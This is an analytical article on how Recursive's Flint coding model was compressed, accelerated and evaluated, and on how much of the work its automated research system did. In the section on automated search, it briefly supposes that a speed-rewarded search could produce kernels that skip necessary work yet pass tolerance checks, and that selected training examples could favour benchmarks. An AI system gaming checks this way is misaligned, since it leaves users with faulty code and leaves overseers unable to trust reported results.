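The speed forecast is fairly reliable, because a team can time a design before training it. Coding performance is much harder to predict from small versions. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better coding agent, and very small models fail at most agentic tasks, so their scores on those tasks would be little help in predicting how a full-size model would do. If the system compared many designs, it may also have picked one whose forecast was too high by chance.

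Which combination is best also depends on how speed is weighed against quality. Suppose one design is 10% faster than another but solves one percentage point fewer of the test tasks. Choosing between them requires deciding how much extra speed makes up for that loss in quality. Recursive doesn't publish the weighting it used, or say whether a person or the system set it.

Flint's good test scores can't confirm that the search chose a good architecture, because the baseline might have scored just as well with the same data and training. In its account of the search, Recursive reports no full-size training run of the baseline. The account also doesn't show how much the automation added, since a simple script that tries every combination on a fixed list could also have explored "different expert configurations and widths". The Eureka Machine may have done more than that, such as proposing designs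 that its developers hadn't thought of, but confirming this would require a record of its experiments.

Some developers publish far more about such decisions. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes the goals, experiments and judgement calls behind a much larger mixture-of-experts model, with 535 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. The model uses eight of 384 experts per token plus two shared ones, and like Flint it mixes sliding-window layers with layers that attend to the whole text. Dial links to the full details and code, and publishes a formula for choosing the size of the optimizer's steps. Under this formula, doubling the model's width reduces the step size by about 21% if everything else stays the same. Other engineers can test the formula on their own models, which they cannot do with Recursive's projection.

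## How the system compressed Flint and made it faster

Recursive says that after Flint was trained, the Eureka Machine searched for a way to store the model's parameters in about 4 bits each without losing much ability, and that it wrote kernels to run the compressed model quickly on Apple's laptop chips and on RTX Spark, Nvidia's platform for Windows laptops. Outsiders can check these results more easily than those of the architecture search, which relied on a forecast.

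### The NVFP4 format

Four bits can form 16 patterns. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, the patterns stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the negatives of these numbers. Zero appears twice, so there are only 15 distinct values. With so few values, the format depends on good scaling, as Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* explains. To store a block of parameters, the software divides them all by a common scale, rounds each result to the nearest of the 15 values, and saves the patterns together with the scale. To use a parameter, the chip multiplies the saved value by the scale.

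The blocks have to be small. In an example from the cloud company Hivenet, one stretch of a table contains 0.02, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.11, and another contains 2.1, 3.4, 4.8 and 5.7. A single scale for the whole table has to be about 0.95, so that the largest number becomes 6, and all four small numbers then round to zero. If the small numbers have their own scale (0.11/6 ≈ 0.018), they become 1, 2, 4 and 6, which convert back to 0.018, 0.037, 0.073 and 0.11, all within 9% of the originals.

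NVFP4 has one scale for every 16 parameters and another for the whole table. The block scale takes up 8 bits, so the real cost per parameter is

4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits.

There is also a gap between 4 and 6. In the second stretch above, 4.8 and 5.7 both round to 6. *Four Over Six* (Cook, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduces such errors by choosing for each block whether the largest number becomes 6 or 4. For the four large numbers here, choosing 4 cuts the sum of squared errors from 1.01 to 0.58.

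Recursive uses the term "quantization recipe" for choices like this, together with the precision of each part and any further training. If each of Flint's 49 layers could use one of three formats, there would be about 2 × 10²³ combinations, which is too many to test. A search therefore has to identify which layers tolerate rounding and focus on the promising combinations.

### What a 71% reduction means

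Constantin, citing TechCrunch, reports that Socher said this low-bit work shrank Flint by 71% with almost no loss in quality. At 16 bits each, Flint's 39.8 billion parameters would take up 79.6 GB. A 71% reduction leaves about 23 GB, or 4.6 bits per parameter. Storing every parameter in NVFP4 would give a 72% reduction, so nearly all of Flint must be in a 4-bit format, with a small remainder at higher precision.

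Other developers' 4-bit models have shrunk a little less. Nvidia published sizes for its 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra and, in a separate post, for the much smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* documents an Alibaba model that someone compressed on a home computer.

| Model | At 16 bits | In the 4-bit version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55.6 GB | 20.6 GB | 63% |
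| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 66 GB | 22 GB | 67% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1,121 GB | 352 GB | 69% |
| Flint | 79.6 GB | about 23 GB | 71% |
| Flint 1.1, standard llama.cpp format | 79.6 GB | 23.4 GB | 71% |

The reduction in size is not much of an achievement by itself. Local Model Watch reports that an automatic conversion tool produced the file in the last row, at 4.71 bits per parameter. (The site lists it as 21.8 GB because it counts in units of 2³⁰ bytes.) If the Eureka Machine's search achieved something, it was keeping the model accurate at that size and making it faster.

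The KV cache also needs memory. By the figures in the previous section, it grows by about 29 kilobytes per token, so a context of 262,144 tokens adds about 7.5 GB, for a total of around 31 GB. The operating system needs memory too, so a laptop with 32 GB can run Flint, but not with a context that long. The machines in Recursive's speed tests had 48 and 64 GB.

### The output layer

The most unusual part of the recipe is how it stores the output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. Recursive says its system stored this layer in 4 bits "against common practice", and the examples above support that description. Nvidia left the output layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra at 16 bits, and the compressed Qwen model also keeps that layer at full precision.

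Developers have good reason to be careful with the output layer. Later layers can partly correct an earlier layer's rounding errors, but no layer follows the output layer. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small error can change which one ranks first. However, each score is a sum of about two thousand products, and their rounding errors partly cancel.

Usually there's also little to gain by compressing this layer, because it is such a small part of the model. In Flint, it is a small part of the file but a large part of what the chip reads for each token. With the vocabulary size and the estimated width from the previous section, the layer has

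150,144 × 2,048 ≈ 307 million parameters.

Each expert has about 3.15 million parameters. This supports that width, since an expert with the usual three tables of 2,048 by 512 numbers would have 3,145,728.

The table shows how the choice affects the amount of reading. It assumes that the other 2.2 billion active parameters are in NVFP4 and that the text so far is short enough that the cache can be ignored.

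| Output layer stored at | Size | Share of the bytes read per token | Speed ceiling on an M4 Pro (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 615 MB | 33% | 148 |
| 8 bits | 307 MB | 20% | 177 |
| 4.5 bits (NVFP4) | 173 MB | 12% | 194 |

If Recursive had followed common practice and left the output layer uncompressed, that layer would have accounted for a third of the data read for each token. Compressing it raises the ceiling on speed by 31%. In a dense model with 35 billion parameters, compressing an output layer of the same size would save only about 2% of the reading, which explains why developers of such models rarely do it. But most of Flint's gain was available at 8 bits, a much safer choice, and going from 8 bits to 4 adds less than 10%.

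The actual speedup is smaller than the rise in the ceiling, because generating a token involves more than reading the parameters. At its reported speed on the M4 Pro, Flint takes 7.6 milliseconds per token. Reading another 442 MB would add about 1.6 milliseconds and lower the speed from 131 to about 108 tokens per second. The decision accounts for roughly a fifth of Flint's speed on that machine, and for less in long sessions, when the cache makes up more of the data being read. It probably affected speed at least as much as the whole architecture search, which gained at most 20%.

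### Recovering the lost accuracy

Rounding tends to reduce accuracy more in small models. The software company Red Hat (2026) tested models in NVFP4 and found that the largest came closest to their original accuracy, while the results for smaller ones varied more.

The standard remedy is quantization-aware training, in which the software keeps a precise copy of every parameter. For each batch of text, it rounds the copy, runs the model with the rounded numbers, and measures how well the model predicts the next token. It then adjusts the precise copy. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the optimizer has no information about which direction would help. Engineers therefore calculate the adjustments as if the rounding had not happened. Over many steps, the parameters move to values at which rounding does less harm.

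In ordinary training of this kind, the target is the token that really came next. Distillation replaces it with the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to every possible token. Here the teacher is Flint itself at 16 bits, and its parameters don't change. A common measure of the difference between the two models is

*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) · log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)),

where *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the quantized model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. *D* is zero only if the two models agree completely.

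Suppose the next word in a program could be "i" or "item", and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, while the rounded model gives them 0.5 and 0.4. If the training text has "item" here, ordinary training will raise the 0.4, moving it further from the teacher's 0.3. Distillation will lower it toward 0.3. Given enough text, the errors in ordinary training average out, but a teacher provides the right target at every token.

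This method was public before Flint. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues) described it in January 2026, and Nvidia had used it for several small models in its Nemotron Nano series, according to Nvidia's *Enable NVFP4 Inference for Nemotron with Quantization-Aware Distillation*. Recursive describes two additions to it.

First, the quantized model trains on its own responses. When a model writes code, it continues from text it has just produced, including any mistakes. If it trained only on other people's finished code, it would not learn to continue from its own errors. Training on its own responses teaches it what the 16-bit model would do next in those situations. Coding agents write thousands of tokens per task, so even a small tendency to go wrong has many chances to cause a mistake.

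Recursive calls the stage "offline" because the system collected the responses in advance instead of generating new ones throughout training. This saves time, since generating text is slow, but the responses gradually become outdated as the model changes. That probably matters little here, because the aim is to restore the model's earlier behaviour, not to teach it anything new.

The second addition is a coreset, a small selection of examples chosen so that training on them works about as well as training on a much larger set. Recursive calls it "self-discovered", which presumably means the system picked the examples, but doesn't give its size or the selection method. The method matters because if the system chose examples by how much they raised scores on Recursive's benchmarks, the selection could favour those benchmarks over other kinds of work.

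According to Recursive, the new stage nearly halved the number of training steps compared with its quantization-aware training baseline, but it probably saved a smaller share of the computing. Calculating the adjustments takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model, so an ordinary step takes about three times as much as a single run. If the baseline had no teacher, running one would add about one more run's worth of arithmetic, making each step about a third larger. Halving the number of steps would then save about a third of the computing, and generating the responses would use up some of that saving.

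It is also unclear how much the Eureka Machine's own ideas contributed. If the baseline was ordinary training without a teacher, the published distillation method might have achieved much of the saving by itself. To separate the two contributions, Recursive would have to report a run that used the 16-bit teacher but standard training text.

The final NVFP4 model scored within 0.7 points of the 16-bit one "across our benchmarks". On a test with 500 tasks, 0.7 points is three or four tasks. The wording doesn't make clear whether 0.7 points is the average loss or the largest loss on any single benchmark. If it is the largest, the result is stronger. The model card for version 1.1 reports a larger loss of 3.4 points for the original Flint in a simulated 4-bit test with several harnesses.

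### The kernels

According to Recursive, the Eureka Machine also wrote kernels for four kinds of work. One group handles low-bit projections, in which the chip multiplies a list of numbers by a table of 4-bit parameters. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips process NVFP4 directly. On a Mac, the kernel has to split each byte into two parameters, look up their values and apply the scale. It does this inside the chip because writing the unpacked numbers back to memory would undo the saving from compression.

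The mixture-of-experts kernels handle many small pieces of work. At 4.5 bits per parameter, one of Flint's experts is about 1.8 MB, which an M4 Pro can read in 6.5 microseconds. Starting a separate kernel for each expert could take almost as long as the work itself, but a specialised kernel can process all six chosen experts together.

The attention kernels read the cache, and in 35 of Flint's layers they can skip anything more than 512 tokens back. Prompt processing needs its own kernels because the model handles many tokens at once. In a batch of 2,048 tokens, each expert receives 48 on average. A good kernel sorts the tokens by expert, so that the chip reads each expert's parameters once and uses them for all of that expert's tokens.

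For Apple's M4 and M5 chips, the system produced what Recursive calls a Metal megakernel, a single program that carries out the entire calculation for one new token, through all 49 layers. Metal is Apple's programming interface for its graphics chips.

### Why fusing saves time

Normally a model's software starts one kernel for part of the attention calculation, waits for it to finish, then starts another for the next part. Towards the end of each kernel, most of the chip's parallel units sit idle while a few are still working. The next kernel then needs time to start. When a model writes for one user, each piece of work is so small that these pauses take up a noticeable share of the total time. The AI company Cohere observed the same problem on data-centre chips, which it says spend "a surprising fraction" of their time waiting in this situation.

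Suppose that each layer needs ten kernels and that the chip loses 3 microseconds after each one. With 49 layers, it would lose about 1.5 milliseconds per token. Flint takes 7.6 milliseconds per token on the M4 Pro, so this delay would reduce its speed from 131 to about 110 tokens per second.

A fused program avoids most of these pauses. It can also keep intermediate results inside the chip instead of writing them to memory for the next kernel to read. And it can start fetching the next layer's parameters while the chip finishes the current one.

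Engineers had built megakernels before Flint. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (September 2026) reported that a megakernel ran a coding model 1.25 to 1.41 times as fast as vLLM, a widely used engine, on an Nvidia H100. This gives an idea of how much fusing might have sped up Flint, although Cohere's model ran at 16 bits on a very different chip.

Megakernels are rare because they are hard to write. With separate kernels, the chip's own software makes sure one step ends before the next begins. In a megakernel, the programmer has to arrange this for thousands of parallel units, and a mistake can make the program freeze or occasionally produce a wrong number. Each megakernel is also useful for only one model on one family of chips. An automated system could make it practical to write a new one for every model, though Recursive hasn't published how much time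 or computing this one took.

### What rec makes visible

Recursive optimised rec for the M4 Pro, M5 Pro and M5 Max, and the code is on GitHub. Recursive's speed claims are for its own engine, so people who run Flint in other programs may get different results.

With the engine's code, a programmer can look for shortcuts in the kernels, such as skipping an expert to which the router gave little weight. They can also run rec and llama.cpp on the same Mac and compare their speed and output. The two programs should use equally compressed versions of the model, because otherwise the test would mix the effect of the kernels with that of storing the output layer in fewer bits.

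Even a complete file history would not show whether the Eureka Machine or an engineer wrote a particular kernel, because a person can submit code that an agent wrote.

### How fast Flint runs

Recursive claims that Flint runs at more than 125 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip and more than 150 on a 64 GB RTX Spark, both with short contexts. 杨 gives the exact results from Recursive's tests as 131.22 and 155.82.

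Reports disagree about the Nvidia machine. 杨 calls it "RTX Spark NIX", almost certainly a misreading of N1X, the name of the chip in RTX Spark laptops according to *NVIDIA「RTX Spark」は何がすごい？* (Leveluplogy, 2026). *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) describes RTX Spark as a line of Windows laptops from several manufacturers, with up to 128 GB of memory. The DGX Spark is a different product, listed separately in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026). It uses the GB10 chip, and its 64 GB version starts at $4,999, according to *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (Kampman, 2026). The two machines are easy to confuse because both come with 64 GB.

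HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA* (2026), a short report on Nvidia's October event in Berlin, gives a higher speed for Flint, 220 tokens per second, but doesn't name the machine. At 4.5 bits per parameter, the chip would have to read about 310 GB per second to reach this speed while generating one token at a time. The DGX Spark's memory delivers 273 GB per second, so the figure probably comes from a faster machine or from a method that produces several tokens per read. For an RTX Spark laptop, 156 tokens per second is the better figure to cite because Recursive states the machine and the conditions.

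According to Constantin, Nvidia reported that the custom code made Flint 55% faster on RTX Spark without changing the model. If Nvidia's final speed was the same 156 tokens per second, the starting speed was about 100. But it is unclear which software Nvidia compared it with, and a slow starting speed would make the gain look large. Nvidia also has a stake in Recursive and sells the chips.

The estimates above make Recursive's claim of "up to twice as fast" plausible. If a rival has 3 billion active parameters and an output layer the same size as Flint's, and keeps that layer at 16 bits and the rest in NVFP4, the chip reads about 1.5 times as much per token as it does for Flint. To make Flint twice as fast, the kernels would then have to provide a further speedup of about 1.3 times. If the rival stores its output layer at 8 bits, that speedup would have to be about 1.5 times. Cohere's gains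 and Nvidia's 55% suggest that speedups of this size are possible, though "up to" means that the claim describes the best case.

Nobody outside Recursive and Nvidia seems to have published a measurement of Flint's speed. The closest outside comparisons are for other models. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (2026) gives Nvidia's own results for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with and without DSpark, a new acceleration feature. RigBase's *Apple M5 Max 48GB (40c, oMLX oQ4e + Lightning MTP)* (2026) lists a result for Ornith 1.5, a coding model with 35 billion total parameters.

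| Model | Machine | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Flint | M4 Pro, 48 GB | 131 |
| Flint | RTX Spark, 64 GB | 156 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | DGX Spark, 64 GB | 73 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with DSpark | DGX Spark, 64 GB | 127 |
| Ornith 1.5 35B-A3B | M5 Max, 48 GB | 177 |

Flint was about twice as fast as Nemotron without DSpark but only 23% faster than Nemotron with it. These tests used different machines and prompts, so the ratios are rough, but they show how much a claim of "twice as fast" depends on which features the rival has switched on. Ornith on the M5 Max was only 35% faster than Flint on the M4 Pro, even though the M5 Max has about twice the memory bandwidth and Ornith was also using multi-token prediction, a method of guessing several tokens ahead. This suggests that Flint and its engine use the available bandwidth well.

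Flint is slower in a coding session than in short tests. Local Model Watch repeats the developer's advice to let Flint 1.1 generate at least 32,768 tokens, including its reasoning, for hard problems. At 131 tokens per second, this would take a little over four minutes, but the growing cache slows the model down. Recursive also charted the average speed over a 128,000-token session, which is more relevant to coding agents than the short-context figure but excludes the time the model spends reading prompts.

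### Why these stages suit automated search

As on SOL-ExecBench in June, a computer can check within seconds whether a new kernel runs faster than a trusted reference version and produces nearly the same numbers, so a search can try many kernels.

Quantization also has a reference, the 16-bit model. A system can run the quantized and 16-bit models on the same text and measure the difference between their probabilities, which takes minutes. This is only a substitute for the real goal, because two recipes with the same average difference may harm performance on long coding tasks unequally if one makes its errors at the tokens that decide a program's logic. The final comparison therefore needs agentic tests. Recursive allowed up to five hours for a single attempt at such a task, so a search can run these tests only on its best few candidates.

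The checks can also miss errors. Requiring identical output would reject correct kernels, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The developer therefore has to allow some difference, and a search that rewards speed may favor kernels that skip necessary work but stay within that limit. Short test prompts are a separate problem because Flint's sliding-window layers drop old tokens only once the text is longer than 513 tokens. A kernel that handled this wrongly would pass every test on a shorter prompt and then fail in almost any real coding session.

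## What Recursive disclosed about data, training, evaluation and human work

Recursive describes in detail only its system's work on Flint's architecture, quantization and kernels. It also credits the system with work on data, optimizers, training recipes and infrastructure, but gives no examples. Much of a model's quality comes from these other stages, so any estimate of how much of Flint is the work of AI depends on them.

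### "Helped develop" and "largely built"

Recursive writes that the Eureka Machine "helped develop nearly every part" of Flint's "model-building stack", meaning the data, methods and software behind the model. Constantin's article uses the stronger wording that AI "largely" built Flint in both its page headline and its search-engine headline, but its text uses "helped build nearly every part". TechCrunch seems to have attributed the stronger wording to Recursive, since the URL of its report, which Constantin links to, contains the words "it says was largely built by AI". The subtitle of Recursive's announcement is the milder "Built with automated research."

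Recursive's phrase means that the system did something useful in nearly every part of building Flint, while "largely built" means that AI did more than half of the work. Neither claim implies the other. Suppose that building Flint took ten equally large pieces of work. If the system did 5% of the work in nine of them, it helped with nearly every part but did only 4.5% of the total. If it did six pieces alone and had no role in the other four, AI largely built the model, but Recursive's sentence would be false.

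"Largely" is also unclear without a unit, such as experiments or decisions. An automated search runs far more experiments than a small team could, so AI could easily have run over 90% of the experiments on Flint and still made almost none of the decisions about what to build.

Another way to measure the system's contribution is to estimate how much worse the model would be without it. Suppose the team alone could have built a model that scores 50 on some test, the system alone could have reached 20, and together they reached 65. Removing the system lowers the score by 15 points, and removing the team lowers it by 45. These losses don't add up to 65, because each side's work depends partly on the other's, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

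Elsewhere in the announcement, Recursive writes that the system's discoveries "helped our small team build Flint". By this account, the team built the model with the system's help. It is therefore accurate to write that, according to Recursive, its system helped develop nearly every part of the model.

### Data and training

For its contribution to "data", the system might, for example, have decided how much code to mix with ordinary text, written a filter that discards poor pages, or generated practice problems for reinforcement learning, or it might only have sped up a slow script. Recursive writes that it "applied the same approach throughout development", which suggests that the system ran scored experiments on data too.

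The claim about optimizers is just as broad, since it would cover both a new algorithm and a better step size. It is plausible because the system had improved the training of small models in June. "Infrastructure" probably means the software that spreads training over many chips and restarts it after a fault. This software suits automated search because engineers can easily measure how many tokens each chip processes per second.

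Recursive's account of the build leaves out basic facts about training: the number of training tokens, the sources of the text, how much of the text AI models wrote, the amount of computing used and the post-training method. Local Model Watch's summary of the model card for version 1.1 leaves them out too. The launch post by Socher that Constantin cites is about compression.

The card gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so the model has little or no information about later events. If work on Flint began in late June or July, the model's training text was almost as recent as it could be. However, the cutoff is for version 1.1, and Recursive may have added newer text after the first release.

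Some competitors publish more than Recursive. Nvidia's *nemotron 3.5 lightning* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. Nvidia pretrained it on over 20 trillion tokens, using a recipe for the 4-bit NVFP4 format. The paper also lists the model's main languages, English and programming languages, and five others it supports.

With a token count, an outsider can estimate the computing that went into a model. The usual formula is

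*C* ≈ 6 · *A* · *D*,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *A* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for a multiplication and an addition to run the model, plus twice as much arithmetic to calculate the adjustments. For Nvidia's model, this gives at least 3.6 × 10²³ operations.

The table applies the formula to Flint for three assumed token counts. The other assumptions are that Recursive used H100 chips and ran them at about 30% of their maximum 16-bit speed, or 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip.

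| Training tokens (assumed) | Operations | Chip-hours | Chips needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 69,000 | 96 |
| 20 trillion | 3.0 × 10²³ | 278,000 | 386 |
| 40 trillion | 6.0 × 10²³ | 556,000 | 772 |

At $3 per chip-hour, even the largest of these runs would cost less than $2 million, not counting experiments and failed attempts. Recursive had raised over $650 million, so it could easily afford to pretrain a model of this size within its four months.

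The token count would also help outsiders judge the Eureka Machine. If Flint matched its rivals after 5 trillion tokens, Recursive's data or training recipe would have to be unusually good, and the Eureka Machine may have contributed to that. If Flint needed 40 trillion, the simplest explanation for its scores would be that Recursive spent more on computing.

### What "from scratch" means

Developers use "from scratch" in several senses. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) describes small coding models "trained from scratch" on records of coding agents at work, with "no general pre-training and no teacher". The smallest, with 22.8 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables, solved 3 of 91 real programming tasks, and one with 905 million solved 34. Chai claims that the models started from untrained parameters, skipped the usual training on a broad range of text, and had no other model as a teacher.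 Chai states the last two claims separately, which suggests that "from scratch" does not cover them by itself.

For Flint, the evidence supports only the claim about untrained parameters. The architecture search varied the widths and expert configurations, which determine the dimensions of the tables that hold a model's parameters. An existing model's tables generally don't fit a design with different widths. Engineers can cut or stretch them to fit, but the model then needs a lot of retraining. 杨's headline makes this reading explicit by changing "built from scratch" to "trained from scratch", but the article adds no evidence for it.

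Outsiders can test whether Flint was built from an earlier public model by comparing the two models' parameters. Fine-tuning usually changes parameters only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's parameters stay close to the original's. Models trained from different random starting values show almost no such similarity. Heavy retraining could hide the connection, so a match would be much stronger evidence than the lack of one.

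Recursive names a teacher, a model whose outputs are used to train another, only for the quantization stage, where the compressed version of Flint learned from the 16-bit version. It is unclear whether Flint had a teacher before that. The team or the system may have used a stronger model from another company to write example solutions. Flint would then have learned partly from that model without inheriting any of its parameters. Even Chai's models learned from text that other models had produced, because coding agents run on language models.

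This affects what Flint can show about self-improvement. If Flint learned to code largely by imitating a stronger model, its release shows that the system can help transfer coding ability to a small, fast model. That is useful, but much easier than making a model better than any existing one.

"From scratch" also doesn't cover the tools used to build Flint. The Eureka Machine runs on language models that Recursive hasn't named. If other companies built those models, Recursive used outside models to make Flint, even if none of their output went into Flint's training data.

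### Who designed and ran the tests

Recursive gives the settings of its tests but does not say whether people or the Eureka Machine designed and ran them. Local Model Watch does not say either in its summary of the version 1.1 card.

Recursive described its evaluation settings fairly clearly. For each token, the software drew at random from the model's 20 most likely candidates, leaving out the least likely of these once the others had at least 95% of the probability. Answers therefore varied between attempts. Recursive averaged five attempts at each single-turn task and at least five at each agentic one, so a task that Flint solved three times out of five counted as 0.6. Averaging reduces the effect of luck but does not correct for a biased choice of tasks.

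Flint had no internet access on the two SWE-Bench tests, which involve fixing problems in existing code. It had access on Terminal-Bench, where an agent works through a computer's command line, but Recursive counted an attempt as a failure if Flint had looked up the solution. Applying this rule requires judgement, because a person or program had to review the attempts and distinguish looking up the solution from consulting ordinary documentation.

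Version 1.1 raises a similar question. According to Local Model Watch, the developers tested it on 407 of the 500 tasks in MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, after removing tasks they considered broken. Removing those tasks is reasonable if nobody can solve them. But removing 93 tasks that a model fails raises its score by 23%, so it matters who decided which tasks were broken and whether they had already seen the results.

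The card also reports a test of 200 tasks in six harness set-ups. Two of the set-ups used the same program, one with its usual names for the tools' inputs and the other with different names. This is a good way to check whether a model has only memorised one program's conventions.

Chai kept development and final testing apart, which helps avoid steering a model towards its tests. A separate measure guided every round of the research before any model attempted the programming tasks. It was the number of bits per byte that a model needed to predict the commands and edits in 495 recorded agent sessions from 66 code repositories. Such a measure can also show progress in models too small to finish many tasks, even before they solve any.

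Recursive doesn't say which scores guided its system. According to Huxiu's *田渊栋加盟RSI实验室* (2026), which is based on a podcast interview, Yuandong Tian regarded interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a way to assess a model earlier and so waste less computing. It is unclear whether Recursive used interpretability this way for Flint.

### What people did

Recursive describes Flint's team as small but doesn't say how many people were on it or what each did. According to Huxiu, the company had about 25 people in June and wanted to grow to 40. Caiming Xiong managed engineering, and he and Tian concentrated on modelling, post-training and the software that controls agents. The other founders' specialities included open-ended agents and computer vision.

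This division of work makes the AI's share of post-training hard to infer. According to Socher, nobody on the team specialised in kernels, so good kernels probably owed little to the staff's expertise. But two of Recursive's founders specialised in post-training, and the main ideas there could well have been theirs.

In an interview published on 7 June, Tian put the technology at level one or two on a scale of ten, according to Huxiu, whose summary doesn't define the levels. He described AI as first taking over tedious, repetitive work and eventually proposing and testing hypotheses by itself. The interview probably appeared before work on Flint began, and the system may have improved since then. Still, such a low rating fits "helped develop" better than "largely built".

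People almost certainly made the decisions that defined the project, although this is an inference. They probably decided to build a coding model, make it run on laptops, tune it for Apple's chips and RTX Spark, and give it away. They probably also chose what Recursive calls "our target benchmarks".

The interview contains hints about the reasons. Tian thought that competition in AI coding was already intense and that users cared most about price and user experience. A fast, free model has advantages on both. Huxiu also reports that the company preferred automated research to short-term commercial projects, and Recursive calls building Flint "a practical test" of the Eureka Machine. Flint may therefore have been mainly a way to try out the system.

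Decisions like these limit what a search can find. At the AI Engineer World's Fair, Recursive's chief executive presented the Eureka Machine as inspired by evolution. An evolutionary search produces many variants and builds on those that score best, so whoever defines the score largely determines where the search goes. For example, a target of laptops with 16 GB of memory would have ruled out a model that takes up 23 GB even after compression. If people chose the target machines, they had already limited the model's size, even if the system chose the number of experts.

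People may also have stepped in during the work by approving expensive runs, repairing code or suggesting ideas. Recursive gives no count of such interventions. A count would help, but Recursive would also need to describe what people did, because restarting a crashed program a hundred times may matter less than suggesting once that the system try 4 bits for the output layer.

### What Recursive has published

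Besides the announcement, Recursive has published Flint's weights, a model card, the rec engine and setup documentation. 杨 reports that there are also compressed versions for Nvidia chips and for Macs. The June post, with its code and experimental output, and Socher's talk describe the Eureka Machine, but both came out months before Flint.

There seems to be no technical report on Flint. Recursive also doesn't appear to have published the training data, the training code, logs of the system's experiments or any ablations, which are training runs that leave out one change to find out how much it contributed.

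Ablations don't have to be expensive. If the Eureka Machine made ten discoveries that went into Flint, testing every combination would take 1,024 runs, but leaving out one at a time would take only 11, including one run with all ten. If each run used a small model and cost 1% as much as training Flint, all 11 would cost 11% as much. The results would show roughly how much each discovery improved a small model, although only the logs could show who or what had made it.

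The table sets out what is known about each stage. Entries with "probably" are inferences.

| Stage | Role that Recursive gives the system | Detail given | Human role | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Tried expert configurations and widths | Parameter counts of the baseline and of Flint | Probably set the aim; unclear who chose the baseline | The final layout, but not the designs the system rejected |
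| Data | Contributed | None | Unknown | Very little, such as whether Flint can recite a particular text |
| Pretraining | Contributed to optimizers and training recipes | None | Unknown | Whether Flint's parameters resemble an earlier model's |
| Training infrastructure | Contributed | None | Unknown | Nothing |
| Post-training | No separate mention, though "training recipes" may include it | None | Unknown, but two founders specialise in it | How the finished model behaves |
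| Evaluation | None | Harnesses, settings and number of attempts | Probably chose the benchmarks | The scores, by running the tests again |
| Quantization | Searched for a recipe and added a distillation stage | Precision of the output layer, choice of teacher, steps saved, accuracy lost | Unknown | The precision of each part and the loss of accuracy |
| Kernels | Wrote specialised kernels, including a megakernel for Macs | Types of kernel, target chips and speeds | Probably chose the machines | The code in rec, its speed and its output |

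### How far outsiders can check the account

Recursive is the only source on how it built Flint, and it has a strong interest in crediting its system. Its investors would probably value a machine that can build models more highly than one good model built by talented engineers. The account could also be wrong without Recursive meaning to mislead anyone. If a researcher suggests a direction and the system works out the details, both have some claim to the result, and the company can choose which to mention. A sceptic can therefore fairly say that Recursive's account doesn't establish the AI's share of the work.

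Some of Recursive's statements can be checked because it released the model and much of the code that runs it. Anyone can open the compressed file to see how many bits the output layer uses, read the engine's code to see whether the Mac version is a single fused program, and rerun the benchmarks. A false statement about any of these would be easy to expose, so Recursive had good reason to describe them accurately. If the statements that can be checked turn out to be true, that is also some reason to believe the rest.

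But the reply mostly supports Recursive's description of the product, because the files don't show who or what had the ideas. The additional trust is also limited, because Recursive knows which of its statements outsiders can check and can be less careful with the others.

The June tests partly fill this gap by showing what the system can do when the score is clear. The claim about kernels is the most credible, because the system beat the best public results on a kernel benchmark and Recursive has released the engine for Macs. Tests on small models give some support to the claims about optimizers and training recipes, though Recursive gives no details of what the system changed in Flint's training. The claim about data has the least support. In the speedrun, for example, the system could not change the training text.

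An independent auditor could learn more without making Recursive's methods public. With access to the logs, the auditor could pick 100 changes at random from Flint's final code and recipes and trace each one to the person or program that first proposed it. If the system had proposed 60, its share of all the changes would be about 60%, give or take 10 percentage points. The auditor would still have to decide how to weigh a new kernel against a small adjustment to a setting, and how to count ideas that a researcher and the system developed together.

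## What tests of the finished model show

Recursive compares Flint with dense models and also says that Flint leads mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion total parameters on agentic coding benchmarks. The company doesn't claim that Flint matches the large closed models.

### Recursive's own scores

The headline chart in Recursive's announcement averages six benchmarks. The table gives version 1.1's scores, which Local Model Watch took from the model card. A dash marks a test whose result appears only in Recursive's October charts.

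| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Flint 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Resolve 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects | 76.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro v2 | Make longer changes to larger codebases | 91.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Do varied jobs through a computer's command line | 64.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve programming-contest problems | – |
| IFBench | Follow unusual instructions that a program can check | – |
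| IFEval | Follow more familiar instructions of this kind, such as a word limit | 96.2% |

The first version scored 89.7% on SWE-Bench Pro v2, according to 杨, and had the best IFBench result in Recursive's comparison. On almost every test, it beat Qwen 3.5, Qwen 3.6 and Laguna, which run on similar hardware. It also beat the dense models Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4 on some tests.

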